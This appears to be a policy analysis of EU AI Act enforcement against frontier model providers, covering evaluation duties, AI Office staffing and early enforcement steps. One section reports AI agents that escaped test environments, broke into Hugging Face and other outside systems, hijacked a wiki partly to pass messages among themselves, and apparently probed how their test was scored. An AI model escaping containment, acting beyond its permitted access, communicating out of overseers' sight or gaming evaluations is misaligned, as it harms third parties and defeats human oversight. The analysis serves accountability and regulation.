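To test for manipulation, Halden might run a large, careful study in which volunteers discuss a political question with the model. It might use the best available method, bring in outside evaluators, report everything, and find that a conversation with the model changes opinions slightly more than a leaflet does. Nobody could say what this implies for an election in which millions of people see material the model has written.

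This is probably not a breach of the evaluation duty, which requires the best available method, not a conclusive answer. Since following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance, the Office could still argue that Halden should have used a more informative test. But it would have to identify one that was available at the time, and the case would become another dispute about the state of the art.

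The duty in point (b) to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", as quoted by the Future of Life Institute, fills part of the gap. Because it covers "possible" risks, the Office would have to show that manipulation was a real possibility and that Halden's response was inadequate, but would not have to prove that the model could swing an election. It could look for evidence in Halden's reasoning. If Halden's only basis in the Model Report for concluding that "the risk is acceptable" was "a small effect on volunteers", the Office could say that Halden had treated a lack of evidence as evidence of safety.

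The Office could also ask whether Halden had gathered the model-independent information that the Code requires. Interviews with election officials or records of past influence campaigns might have shown who would use the model and how. A provider has more reason to look for such information when its test is largely inconclusive.

But if Halden had followed the whole Code, and not just its rules on testing, point (b) would not help the Office much. Halden would have gathered that information, acknowledged the uncertainty, widened its safety margin and added safeguards. Providers can use the Code to demonstrate compliance with all four duties in Article 55(1), including point (b). To prove a breach, the Office would have to show that these precautions were still inadequate, although the Act does not specify how much risk is acceptable. The Office would also struggle to show negligence if Halden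 had been open about the limits of its test.

A non-signatory could follow the same procedure and present it as an alternative means of compliance. The argument under both points would be much the same, but the provider would have to justify the procedure itself. If the Commission imposed a fine, it would not have to take account of commitments under the Code, because the provider would have made none.

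Under Article 93, the Commission can require mitigation without a breach. It could evaluate Halden's model on the systemic-risk ground and, if the result raised serious and substantiated concern, ask for stronger safeguards even though Halden had obeyed the law. This suits the situation better than a fine, but the Office's experts would face the same scientific problem as Halden's. They might learn more from access to the weights or to data on real use. If the best available test still could not show whether the model was dangerous, though, the Office would struggle to substantiate its concern.

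## Does the AI Office have the people and tools?

In the summer of 2026, about 70 people worked in the two AI Office units that enforce the AI Act. Just under 40 of them were in the AI safety unit, which assesses the most advanced models. They can probably read the main providers' Model Reports carefully, but there are far too few of them to repeat most of the tests.

### How many people can judge a test?

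Published staff figures range from 36 to 145, mostly because they count different groups:

- In autumn 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, the whole Office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit 35 more by the end of the year.
- In the months before August 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technological sovereignty, told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.
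- On 28 July 2026, The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* gave a figure of 36 for the safety unit alone.
- At about the same time, a Commission official counted 145 staff in the whole Office, with 38 in the safety unit and 34 in the regulation and compliance unit, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.
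- In late September 2026, the New York Times put the safety unit at about 40 people, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

The totals are consistent. Kroet reported about 100 full-time posts in May 2025, so the Office grew by nearly half in a little over a year. The figures for the safety unit differ by only a few people, but growth cannot explain the difference, because Virkkunen's figure is higher than the two from the summer even though it is older. She may have included vacant posts or staff on loan from national governments. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives 71 for the two enforcement units together, one fewer than the sum of the official's figures.

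Only some of these people can judge whether a test was good enough. The European Commission lists technology specialists, lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrative assistants among the Office's staff. Virkkunen said that most of the safety unit's 38 staff, which means at least 20 people, had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The regulation and compliance unit presumably has more of the lawyers, and its work also covers banned uses and high-risk systems.

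The Office therefore has between 20 and 40 people who could judge whether Halden, the fictional provider, should have kept improving its model's tools. Their expertise is probably deepest in hacking, where evaluation methods are also the most mature. The Office probably depends more on outsiders for work on biological weapons or manipulation.

### What the 38 extra people are for

On 31 July 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The posts are mainly for work outside the safety unit, so they will not double that unit's size.

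The number almost certainly comes from the financial statement that the Commission attached to its Digital Omnibus proposal in November 2025, which the Council of the EU has published. The Commission estimated that the Office's new tasks would require 53 full-time posts, 15 filled by moving existing staff and 38 by new people.

Those new tasks concern AI systems rather than models. The Omnibus makes the Office the sole supervisor of many products whose developer also built the underlying model, and of AI in very large online platforms and search engines. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists some exceptions, including systems for law enforcement and border management. The Office will handle complaints and serious incidents involving these products and, for some of them, carry out checks before they go on sale. The Commission expects this work to help somewhat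 with model evaluations, since staff who examine a company's chatbot also learn about its model. But if the 38 posts are late, the Office will have to divide its existing staff between the new tasks and model evaluations.

The Commission is also looking for about 40 contract staff during 2027, mainly for the two enforcement units. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invites applications from technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals, but does not give a number for each role. The posts depend on the 2027 budget, and the Commission reserves the right to postpone or cancel them. They may largely be the same posts as the 38 in the financial statement, which are also for contract staff and other non-permanent employees, so adding the two numbers could count many posts twice.

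### Why hiring is slow

Low pay is the best-known obstacle to hiring. Transformer found that the Office's job advertisements offered salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, on which EU staff pay little tax. Technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the Act, said the Office's salaries would be good in almost any other sector. The Commission's fixed pay scales leave it little room to make exceptions for AI researchers.

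The hiring process makes this worse. It takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. The 2026 call does not look much faster. Candidates must fill in a form, register separately in the EU's recruitment database, and pass a selection test before they can start. The Commission searches the applications whenever a post becomes free. Successful candidates get a one-year contract, which the Commission can extend to six years in total. That is a weak offer for somebody who would have to leave a permanent job and move to Brussels.

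Nationality rules reduce the number of candidates. The 2026 call is open only to EU citizens, and Transformer also describes informal pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, said there were few European AI experts to begin with, and that many had moved to the United States or cities such as London and Paris.

The citizenship rule allows exceptions. Kroet recalls that the Commission chose an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as its chief competition economist in 2023 and pointed out that EU institutions may employ people from outside the EU under certain conditions. She withdrew after a political backlash that included criticism from the French president. The Commission could probably use the same exception to hire a leading American or British evaluator, but it has reason to expect another backlash.

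The Office has still recruited some strong people. Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, was the safety unit's first member. Simon Möller came from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK's AISI. The Commission recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds of hiring in 2024. But at least two people left the Office for AISI in 2025.

Senior posts took the longest to fill. When the Office opened in 2024, it had no lead scientific adviser and no head of the safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024). Both posts were still empty when Transformer published its article more than a year later. The Commission announced an adviser in August 2026.

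### How the UK institute compares

AISI is the obvious comparison because it also tests frontier models for a government. According to Transformer, it had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. It started with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million. No later figures are as detailed, but in a recruitment notice, *Expression of Interest*, AISI still calls itself the world's largest and best-funded team of its kind.

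AISI's total of 250 exaggerates the difference, since the AI Office has 145 staff. Technical staff are a better comparison, and AISI had 90 while the safety unit had 20 to 40. AISI's researchers also have no law to enforce, so they can spend more of their time on tests.

AISI's experience suggests that pay is not the Office's main problem. AISI can pay more than the usual civil service rates, but still less than companies do. Even so, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with bringing top technical people into government. Geoffrey Irving joined from DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. AISI accepts nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs, and its founders deliberately kept it clear of much of the civil service's bureaucracy. The Commission could copy some of this without matching Silicon Valley salaries, for example by offering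 longer contracts and making decisions in weeks.

The AI Office has one large advantage over AISI, which is a legal right to see a model. AISI depends on companies' goodwill. In September 2026, the White House asked AI companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them, and AISI regained access only after 17 days, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount. Before its powers began, the AI Office and its outside evaluators also struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Next Web. Since August 2026, a provider that refuses access for a formal evaluation has risked a fine.

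Staff and legal powers cannot fully replace each other. Even with the best hacking specialists in Europe, AISI could have no model to test, and the AI Office could obtain full access to a model but have nobody free to test it. The AI Office can at least use some of AISI's tools, because Inspect, AISI's software for running evaluations, is open source and several other national institutes already use it.

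### Contractors and other help

The Office's most important outside help comes from a €9.08 million tender for technical assistance. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes six lots. Five each cover one type of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and sociotechnical risks. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* values the first three at €1.8 million, €2 million and €1.8 million, which leaves about €3.5 million for the other three.

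The official notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, says the Office wants contractors to help it monitor compliance and assess risks from general-purpose models. AuftragSelect's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, an entry on a German procurement site, describes two of the contractors' tasks. They hold workshops with the Office to produce harm scenarios and corresponding thresholds, and they build new evaluation tools that only the Commission can use.

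Private tests and the Office's own risk thresholds would both fill gaps in the Code. A provider cannot train its model on a test it has never seen, so a private test should give a more reliable result than a public benchmark. The thresholds could be even more useful, because providers set their own risk tiers. If the Office had a threshold for a similar scenario, it could ask a provider with a much higher one to explain the difference.

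The research organisation FAR.AI leads the consortium that won the first lot. It has promised threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. The other members include SaferAI, GovAI and SecureBio. SecureBio, which announced its selection in February 2026, will develop the evaluations of biological threats and already had a similar contract with the American government.

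The Office is buying real expertise, but its contracts don't add to the small number of qualified evaluators. Christoph writes that the pool of people qualified to assess frontier models is even smaller than the Office's own staff. SecureBio also tested GPT-6 Astra, so the Office would have to consider any contract SecureBio had with OpenAI before appointing SecureBio staff to examine that model.

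Other EU bodies can help with particular questions. The cybersecurity agency ENISA supports the AI Office's parent department in the Commission, and Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house scientific service, can contribute research on evaluation methods. The lead scientific adviser, Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, has a role that includes model testing and evaluation, along with innovation and adoption, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). He and the 60-member scientific panel can tell the Office whether a method is sound, but they can't replace a team that runs tests every week.

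Computing power could also limit what the Office can do. AISI's hacking tests allowed up to 50 million tokens for each attempt at a task, so ten attempts at each of 71 tasks could use up to 35.5 billion tokens. At an assumed price of €5 per million tokens, that would cost up to €178,000 for one model and one risk. Eleven such tests would cost as much as the whole cyber lot. Many attempts would end well before the limit, so the real bill should be lower. The Office could also stop early if the model succeeded quickly, but to confirm that a model lacked an ability, it would have to let the failing attempts run.

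### How much work is there?

No official estimate shows how many people the evaluation duty requires, but a rough calculation helps. It uses these assumptions:

- There are ten providers, the middle of the range of 5 to 15 that the Code's chairs expected.
- Each sends two full Model Reports a year, in line with the Code's six-monthly updates.
- Reviewing a report takes 20 person-weeks. Two specialists spend two weeks on each of the four compulsory risks, and colleagues spend another four weeks on safeguards, legal questions and letters to the provider.
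- Repeating a provider's test for one risk takes 40 person-weeks, or four people for ten weeks. The testing itself takes four of those weeks, which matches the Code's example of 20 business days.
- A full-time employee works 42 weeks a year.

The person-week figures are guesses, and a simple model would need less time than a new frontier model.

| What the Office does | Calculation | Person-weeks a year | Full-time staff needed |
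|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews every report | 20 reports × 20 | 400 | 10 |
| Also repeats one test for every fourth report | 400 + 5 tests × 40 | 600 | 14 |
| Reviews three reports a year from each of 15 providers | 45 reports × 20 | 900 | 21 |
| Reviews 20 reports and repeats the tests for all four risks each time | 400 + 80 tests × 40 | 3,600 | 86 |

Suppose 25 people in the safety unit have the necessary technical skills and can spend half their time on this work, with the rest going to guidance, new tools, incidents and meetings. The Office would then have the equivalent of 12 or 13 full-time reviewers. They could review every report from ten providers, but would fall slightly behind if they also repeated five tests a year. Repeating every test would take about seven times as many people.

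An annual total also does not show busy periods. If three providers released new models in the same month, their reports would need 60 person-weeks of review, but the Office would have about 50 available. A biologist could not take over work from an overloaded hacking specialist. Any delay means the public uses a new model for longer before anyone outside the provider has checked the report.

A contested case would take far more time. If six of these specialists spent a year on a dispute over Halden's elicitation, that would use almost half the Office's review capacity. The Office could probably manage one such case at a time, but two would leave almost nobody to read new reports.

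The calculation also suggests roughly how many staff would be enough. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph, who doesn't report how it reached that figure. If the same share of those 160 people were technical, and the technical staff had half their time free, they could review all 45 reports in the table's third row and repeat about seven tests. A staff of 160 therefore seems a reasonable aim if the number of providers grows as the Code's chairs expected. The two units would have about 111 people, well below that number, if the Commission filled all 40 contract posts.

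Others have asked for more staff. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the safety and compliance units should have at least 200 staff between them. According to an opinion article in the European Business Review, Virkkunen had promised 200 staff to enforce the Digital Services Act, a separate law that regulates online platforms.

### Is a small team enough?

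The argument for a small team is that, under the Code, providers do most of the testing themselves or appoint and pay outside evaluators to do it. Halden, for example, added stronger safeguards because of an outside company's result, without the AI Office running any tests. On this view, the Office needs enough people to spot a weak report, send it back with good questions, and test a model only when the answers are poor.

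In its answers to common questions, the European Commission calls technical dialogues with providers its "first tool of choice" for assessing compliance, and it has held them since 2025. In its financial statement for the Omnibus, it described staffing as sufficient for the Office's existing supervision and requested more people only because the Omnibus would add new tasks. Providers do not know which tests the Office will repeat, so even five repeated tests a year could make all of them more careful, just as a tax authority can encourage compliance without auditing every company.

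Chloé Touzet of SaferAI drew a similar conclusion from the staff shortage, telling Tech Policy Press that the Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. SaferAI belongs to one of the consortiums that work for the Office, so it knows the Office's needs well but may also benefit if the Office relies more on contractors.

The argument against a small team is that even a thorough report can omit what the provider never tried. A reviewer would have to know how people get the best out of such models to see that Halden's model needed somewhere to keep notes, and the surest way to learn that is to run tests regularly. A team that only reads reports would gradually lose this skill as the methods changed.

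Outside evaluators do not fully solve the problem either, because providers often give them too little time. If the Office finds that an outside evaluation was too short, somebody still has to do the missing work. The provider can often do it, but not where the Office doubts the provider's methods.

Five members of the European Parliament from several political groups wrote to the Commission on 18 May 2026 that the Office's resources did not appear to be growing in line with "the scale and complexity of its foreseen tasks", according to The Next Web. The Omnibus, which came into force two months later, has added to those tasks.

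The argument for a small team is convincing for missing evaluations and obvious mistakes, which reviewers can find in documents. It is much weaker for close disputes about elicitation, where the Office's best evidence would come from running a better test itself. The Office could partly make up for having few staff by repeating only one kind of test in most years, probably hacking, and using contractors for the rest. But providers would then have less reason to worry about being caught with a poor test of manipulation.

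Hungary has instead proposed placing EU safety teams inside AI companies. These teams could watch a test as it happened and ask the engineers why they stopped, rather than reconstructing it months later from a report. METR's staff already have a similar position at Anthropic, but by agreement. The AI Act provides for requests and evaluations, not a permanent presence, so the EU would probably need the companies' consent or a new law.

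The Office would also need three experts at each of ten companies. Those 30 people would outnumber the 25 or so technical specialists assumed for the whole safety unit. The salaries would be affordable, at roughly €3 million a year before travel and housing, based on the €4.86 million a year that the Omnibus statement budgets for 48 contract staff and national experts (about €101,000 each). But the Office would have to find 30 more EU citizens who understand frontier models and are willing to work on one-year contracts, many of them in California.

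## What has enforcement shown since August 2026?

In its first four months with enforcement powers, the AI Office sent formal questions to more than 30 companies. By 6 December 2026 it had not announced any formal proceedings, model evaluations of its own, required measures or fines. But the Commission is reportedly preparing cases against OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models broke into other organisations' computers during tests.

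### A year of dialogue

Before August 2026 the AI Office could only persuade. In what the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues", it discussed with providers how they could better assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Commission still prefers these talks. It expected them to continue after August and perhaps intensify, with the formal powers reserved for cases where talking is not enough.

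In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, recalls the Office's approach in that year as very cooperative, though he saw it from the companies' side. Dialogue has a practical advantage for evaluations. The Office could ask Halden, the fictional provider, why it stopped improving its model's tools, and Halden could run more tests without anybody having to prove a breach. But the Commission has not said which tests, if any, providers changed as a result, so outsiders cannot judge how well dialogue works.

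### The first formal requests

Mätzler dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers began. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them, so the date of 29 August given in some reports is too late for the first batch. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026) says the Commission confirmed the number on 1 September, and describes the requests as a preliminary step before a possible investigation.

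The Office titled these requests "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company can be fined for giving a misleading answer to a simple request, but not for leaving it unanswered. The AI Act has no such exemption, so a provider that ignores one of these requests risks a fine.

The requests had two strands, one on safety and security and the other mainly on copyright and transparency, according to remarks by Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). Providers of systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions about Article 55. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the requests focused on how providers protect their models from security threats, whether they allow independent external testing, and how they monitor models after release.

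External testing is the reported topic closest to the evaluation duty. The Office could learn from the answers how long each provider's outside testers had and what they could see, which is hard to compare from system cards. The reported topics don't include how well providers elicit their models' abilities in their own tests, although the Article 55 questions may have covered it.

The Commission has not published a list of recipients and, according to Cornelißen, would not say in September whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. Cornelißen says most were companies not yet in informal contact with the Office. That roughly fits the Commission's promise to trust signatories more. In May, Christoph had instead suggested that the Office write to all signatories at the start and ask them to show how they were keeping their commitments. That would have exposed gaps before they became accepted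 practice.

The Office has launched a complaint tool, in addition to its whistleblower tool and its channel for downstream companies. Such channels could be important, because outside researchers revealed two of OpenAI's 2026 incidents.

### Models that broke out of their tests

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment during cybersecurity evaluations and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that more than 700 agents had escaped OpenAI's controls. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three cases in which its models had entered the systems of outside organisations. It blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case by 9 September, and Google reported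 a similar one on 18 September.

In these incidents, the companies were running the kind of test that the Code calls for, so the incidents do not show that they failed to evaluate their models. A break-in at a real company is also stronger evidence of hacking ability than success on an undefended practice network. The companies failed to contain the tests, which mainly concerns their duties to mitigate risks and to secure the models.

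An escape can also spoil the evaluation. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face incident, found that the agents seemed to be acting mainly to learn how the test was scored. A score earned with that knowledge may be a poor measure of an agent's hacking skill. If a provider reported such a score without disclosing the escape, the AI Office could question the test's internal validity under Appendix 3.

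OpenAI and Anthropic gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Commissioner Virkkunen announced in Dublin on 14 October that the Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models in use, but she did not name the companies. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), she had told the scientific panel on 9 October that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

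The European Commission had convened that panel meeting specially to discuss loss-of-control incidents, along with the monitorability of models and AI systems that improve themselves. The panel met again on 23 November, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The panel is not publicly known to have issued a formal alert.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays the report and the Commission's response that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Office had also wanted to know whether the breaches affected any organisations in the EU, which matters because Article 55 concerns systemic risks "at Union level".

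The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra since September at the latest and was testing both. The testing gives the EU some technical knowledge of the models, but it is not a formal evaluation by the AI Office.

### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

Critics of the Commission argue that both companies' incidents happened during testing, so they are exempt under Article 2(8), which covers research and testing before release. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus. He describes the Act as product legislation, which makes it awkward to apply to a model that nobody has yet sold but that has already interacted with real systems.

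The Commission still holds that the duties cover a model's whole lifecycle. The wording of Article 55(1)(b) supports this position, because it covers risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its release and use. The Code also applies throughout the lifecycle. But a signatory's promise under the Code cannot widen the scope of the Act, and "development" could be read more narrowly, as referring to risks that arise in training and do harm once the model is on sale.

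Faisal reports that unnamed Commission officials also consider a test's effects. In their view, the exemption stops protecting a test once an escaped agent affects people outside the laboratory, such as Hugging Face's users in the EU. This makes sense as policy, since legislators presumably exempted research because it was unlikely to harm the public. The text supports it less well, because Article 2(8) exempts a kind of activity and contains no condition that ends the exemption if the activity goes wrong.

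The same paragraph contains an exception for "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. A court would have to stretch that definition to cover agents that got onto the internet by accident, since OpenAI intended to keep them in a closed environment.

The Commission's best argument may be that some of the models were already on the market. Faisal identifies the models in Anthropic's three cases as Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal model. Anthropic had published safety results for Opus 4.7 by early June, so the model was probably on sale before the company halted its cyber tests on 23 July. The incident could have happened earlier, however. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, which is generally available.

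The Commission's guidelines treat versions built on the same pre-training run as one model. If one version was already on sale in the EU, a test of another might therefore no longer count as testing "prior to" release. The same argument could apply to OpenAI's agents, depending on which models they ran on. Anthropic's unreleased model would be the hardest case for the Commission, unless it shared a pre-training run with a released one. The Commission has declined to say which model versions are available in the EU.

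Under this argument, the exemption would protect little of developers' later research, because they reuse one pre-training run for many versions. A court might hesitate to accept that, and the guidelines do not bind courts.

The Hugging Face break-in happened in July 2026, when the duties already applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines, so OpenAI could also argue that a fine for what it did that month would be retroactive. The Commission could reply that OpenAI already had the duty and only the means of enforcing it came later, but it would be safer to build the case on the companies' conduct since 2 August.

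It could do so without relying on the tests themselves. Signatories have promised to reassess risks after a serious incident. Suppose an unreleased version of Halden's model broke into a real hospital's systems during a test, while a closely related version was on sale. The AI Office could ask whether Halden had revised its estimate of the cyber risk from the version on sale, and whether the filter was still enough. If Halden had changed nothing, the research exemption would not help it, because its failure would concern a model on the market after enforcement began. The case would also concern the evaluation duty much more directly, because the Office would be asking what Halden learned from a test and how it responded.

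### Did OpenAI report its incidents?

The separate duty to report serious incidents should be easier to enforce than a duty to test well, because the Office mainly has to establish what happened, when the provider knew, and when it reported.

OpenAI did report the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the Act required this, but that future incidents may not qualify. The other two known cases are less clear:

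- **RubyGems.** In May, OpenAI's agents used this online registry of software packages without permission. RubyGems suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI says the agents were only carrying out harmless tasks and collecting public information. It filed no formal incident report, as the Commission confirmed to Euractiv.
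- **A German-language wiki.** OpenAI's agents took over a dormant site for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, partly to pass messages to one another. The Commission says OpenAI filed a report but will not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Reuters found that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks before the company confirmed the incident on 5 September.

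Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki case. The Commission confirmed to Reuters on 7 September that OpenAI had, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, says it had not. The Commission's confirmation is better evidence, and Euractiv may have relied on its earlier coverage.

Euractiv also points out that the Act does not make clear how serious an incident has to be before a provider must report it. The Code sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the wiki case fits neither category well. OpenAI could therefore argue that its silence on RubyGems followed from a narrow but reasonable reading of the law. By then the Office had been in regular contact with the leading providers for about a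 year without reaching a shared understanding of what they must report. The Office and the providers are likely to disagree even more about the meaning of "state of the art" than about "serious".

The duty still has some effect. No US law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents, according to Fortune (2026), so the AI Office received reports that a US regulator might not have received. Regnier has warned companies that a report is more than "a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures they plan to take.

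### Criticism from Parliament

Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the AI Office has the legal powers it needs. He told Soares that the Commission should now support it politically and provide enough resources and expertise for it to act at once. He also calls for clearer rules and fines large enough to deter irresponsible companies, but does not want to ban research. Axel Voss made a similar demand for resources in 2024, when he called for at least 200 staff.

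The Commission says publicly that it has enforcement tools and is using them. When a journalist asked in September about a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive to slow AI development, a spokesperson said the EU had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards. On 11 September Regnier called the Act "fully enforced" and said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He said recalling models was possible in extreme cases. Agence Europe reported that Virkkunen had earlier told a member of Parliament that, from August, providers would have to answer requests for information and, where necessary, give access to their models.

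The Commission is right about its powers over models on the EU market, but less convincing about models in testing, where its authority depends on contested readings of the Act. "Fully enforced" also overstated what had happened, since the Office had so far only requested information. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said such requests were a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act.

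Even the strongest measure might not solve the problem. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider facing a market restriction could say it had fixed the fault or switched to a different model. He thinks regulators should focus on preventing the next incident, for example by checking whether signatories keep their commitments and perhaps by restricting a model's internet access until its provider has solved the safety problem. A recall would also do nothing about an agent that escapes before its release.

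### How the pace compares with the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act is the best guide to how quickly enforcement normally proceeds, because the Commission enforces it directly against the largest online platforms, much as it enforces the rules on general-purpose models.

| Step | Digital Services Act | AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement begins | August 2023 | August 2026 |
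| Large round of information requests | January 2024, to 17 companies | August 2026, to more than 30 companies |
| First formal proceeding | December 2023, against X | None by 6 December 2026 |
| First fine | December 2025, €120 million for X | None by 6 December 2026 |

The AI Office was quicker to send requests on a large scale. The Commission contacted 17 companies, including Amazon, Apple and Meta, in January 2024, according to Reuters' *EU sends information request to 17 tech firms including Amazon, Apple, Meta* (2024). The Commission took just under four months to open its case against X, so a case against OpenAI or Anthropic in December or January would open after nearly the same amount of time.

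It is also normal for a regulator to ask questions for a while without opening a case. In March 2024 the Commission asked Microsoft about risks from the generative AI features in its search engine, Bing. Two months later it sent a legally binding request with a ten-day deadline, according to the European Commission's *Commission compels Microsoft to provide information under the Digital Services Act* (2024). By comparison, the Office was not slow when it was still reading replies in early December.

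The AI Office had one advantage in this comparison, because providers had been under the duties for a year before enforcement began and the Office had spent that year talking to them. But Christoph notes that the team behind the Digital Services Act had a larger staff and experience from years of competition cases.

The first four months show that the AI Office will use its lightest formal power quickly and will press a company whose voluntary answers fall short. The Office is not known to have started a dispute over the quality of an evaluation, so there is almost no evidence about whether it could win one. A lack of fines by next summer would also mean little, because none of the early cases under the Digital Services Act led to a fine in the first year.

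The X case suggests that the Commission can prove a breach soonest when officials can check it directly. The fine of December 2025 concerned the design of X's blue checkmarks, its register of advertisements and researchers' access to its data, all of which officials could largely check by looking at the site. The Commission left the harder questions, about how well X dealt with illegal content and manipulation, for later. In an AI Act case, a missing evaluation or a late incident report would be similarly easy to check, while weak elicitation would be harder to prove, like the questions the Commission postponed.

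If the AI Office kept the same pace, its first fine would come in about November 2028. By then the model in the case would probably be several generations old. For the public, the fine would matter mainly as a warning to providers about how to test later models.

The Commission may also be able to use the Digital Services Act. In September 2026 it designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (Euronews, 2026), which puts the service under that Act's strictest rules. The maximum fine is 6% of turnover, twice that under the AI Act. But those rules concern the risks a service poses to its users and to society. The Commission could use them to ask how ChatGPT affects elections, for instance, but they would be of little use if a company had poorly tested an unreleased model's hacking ability.
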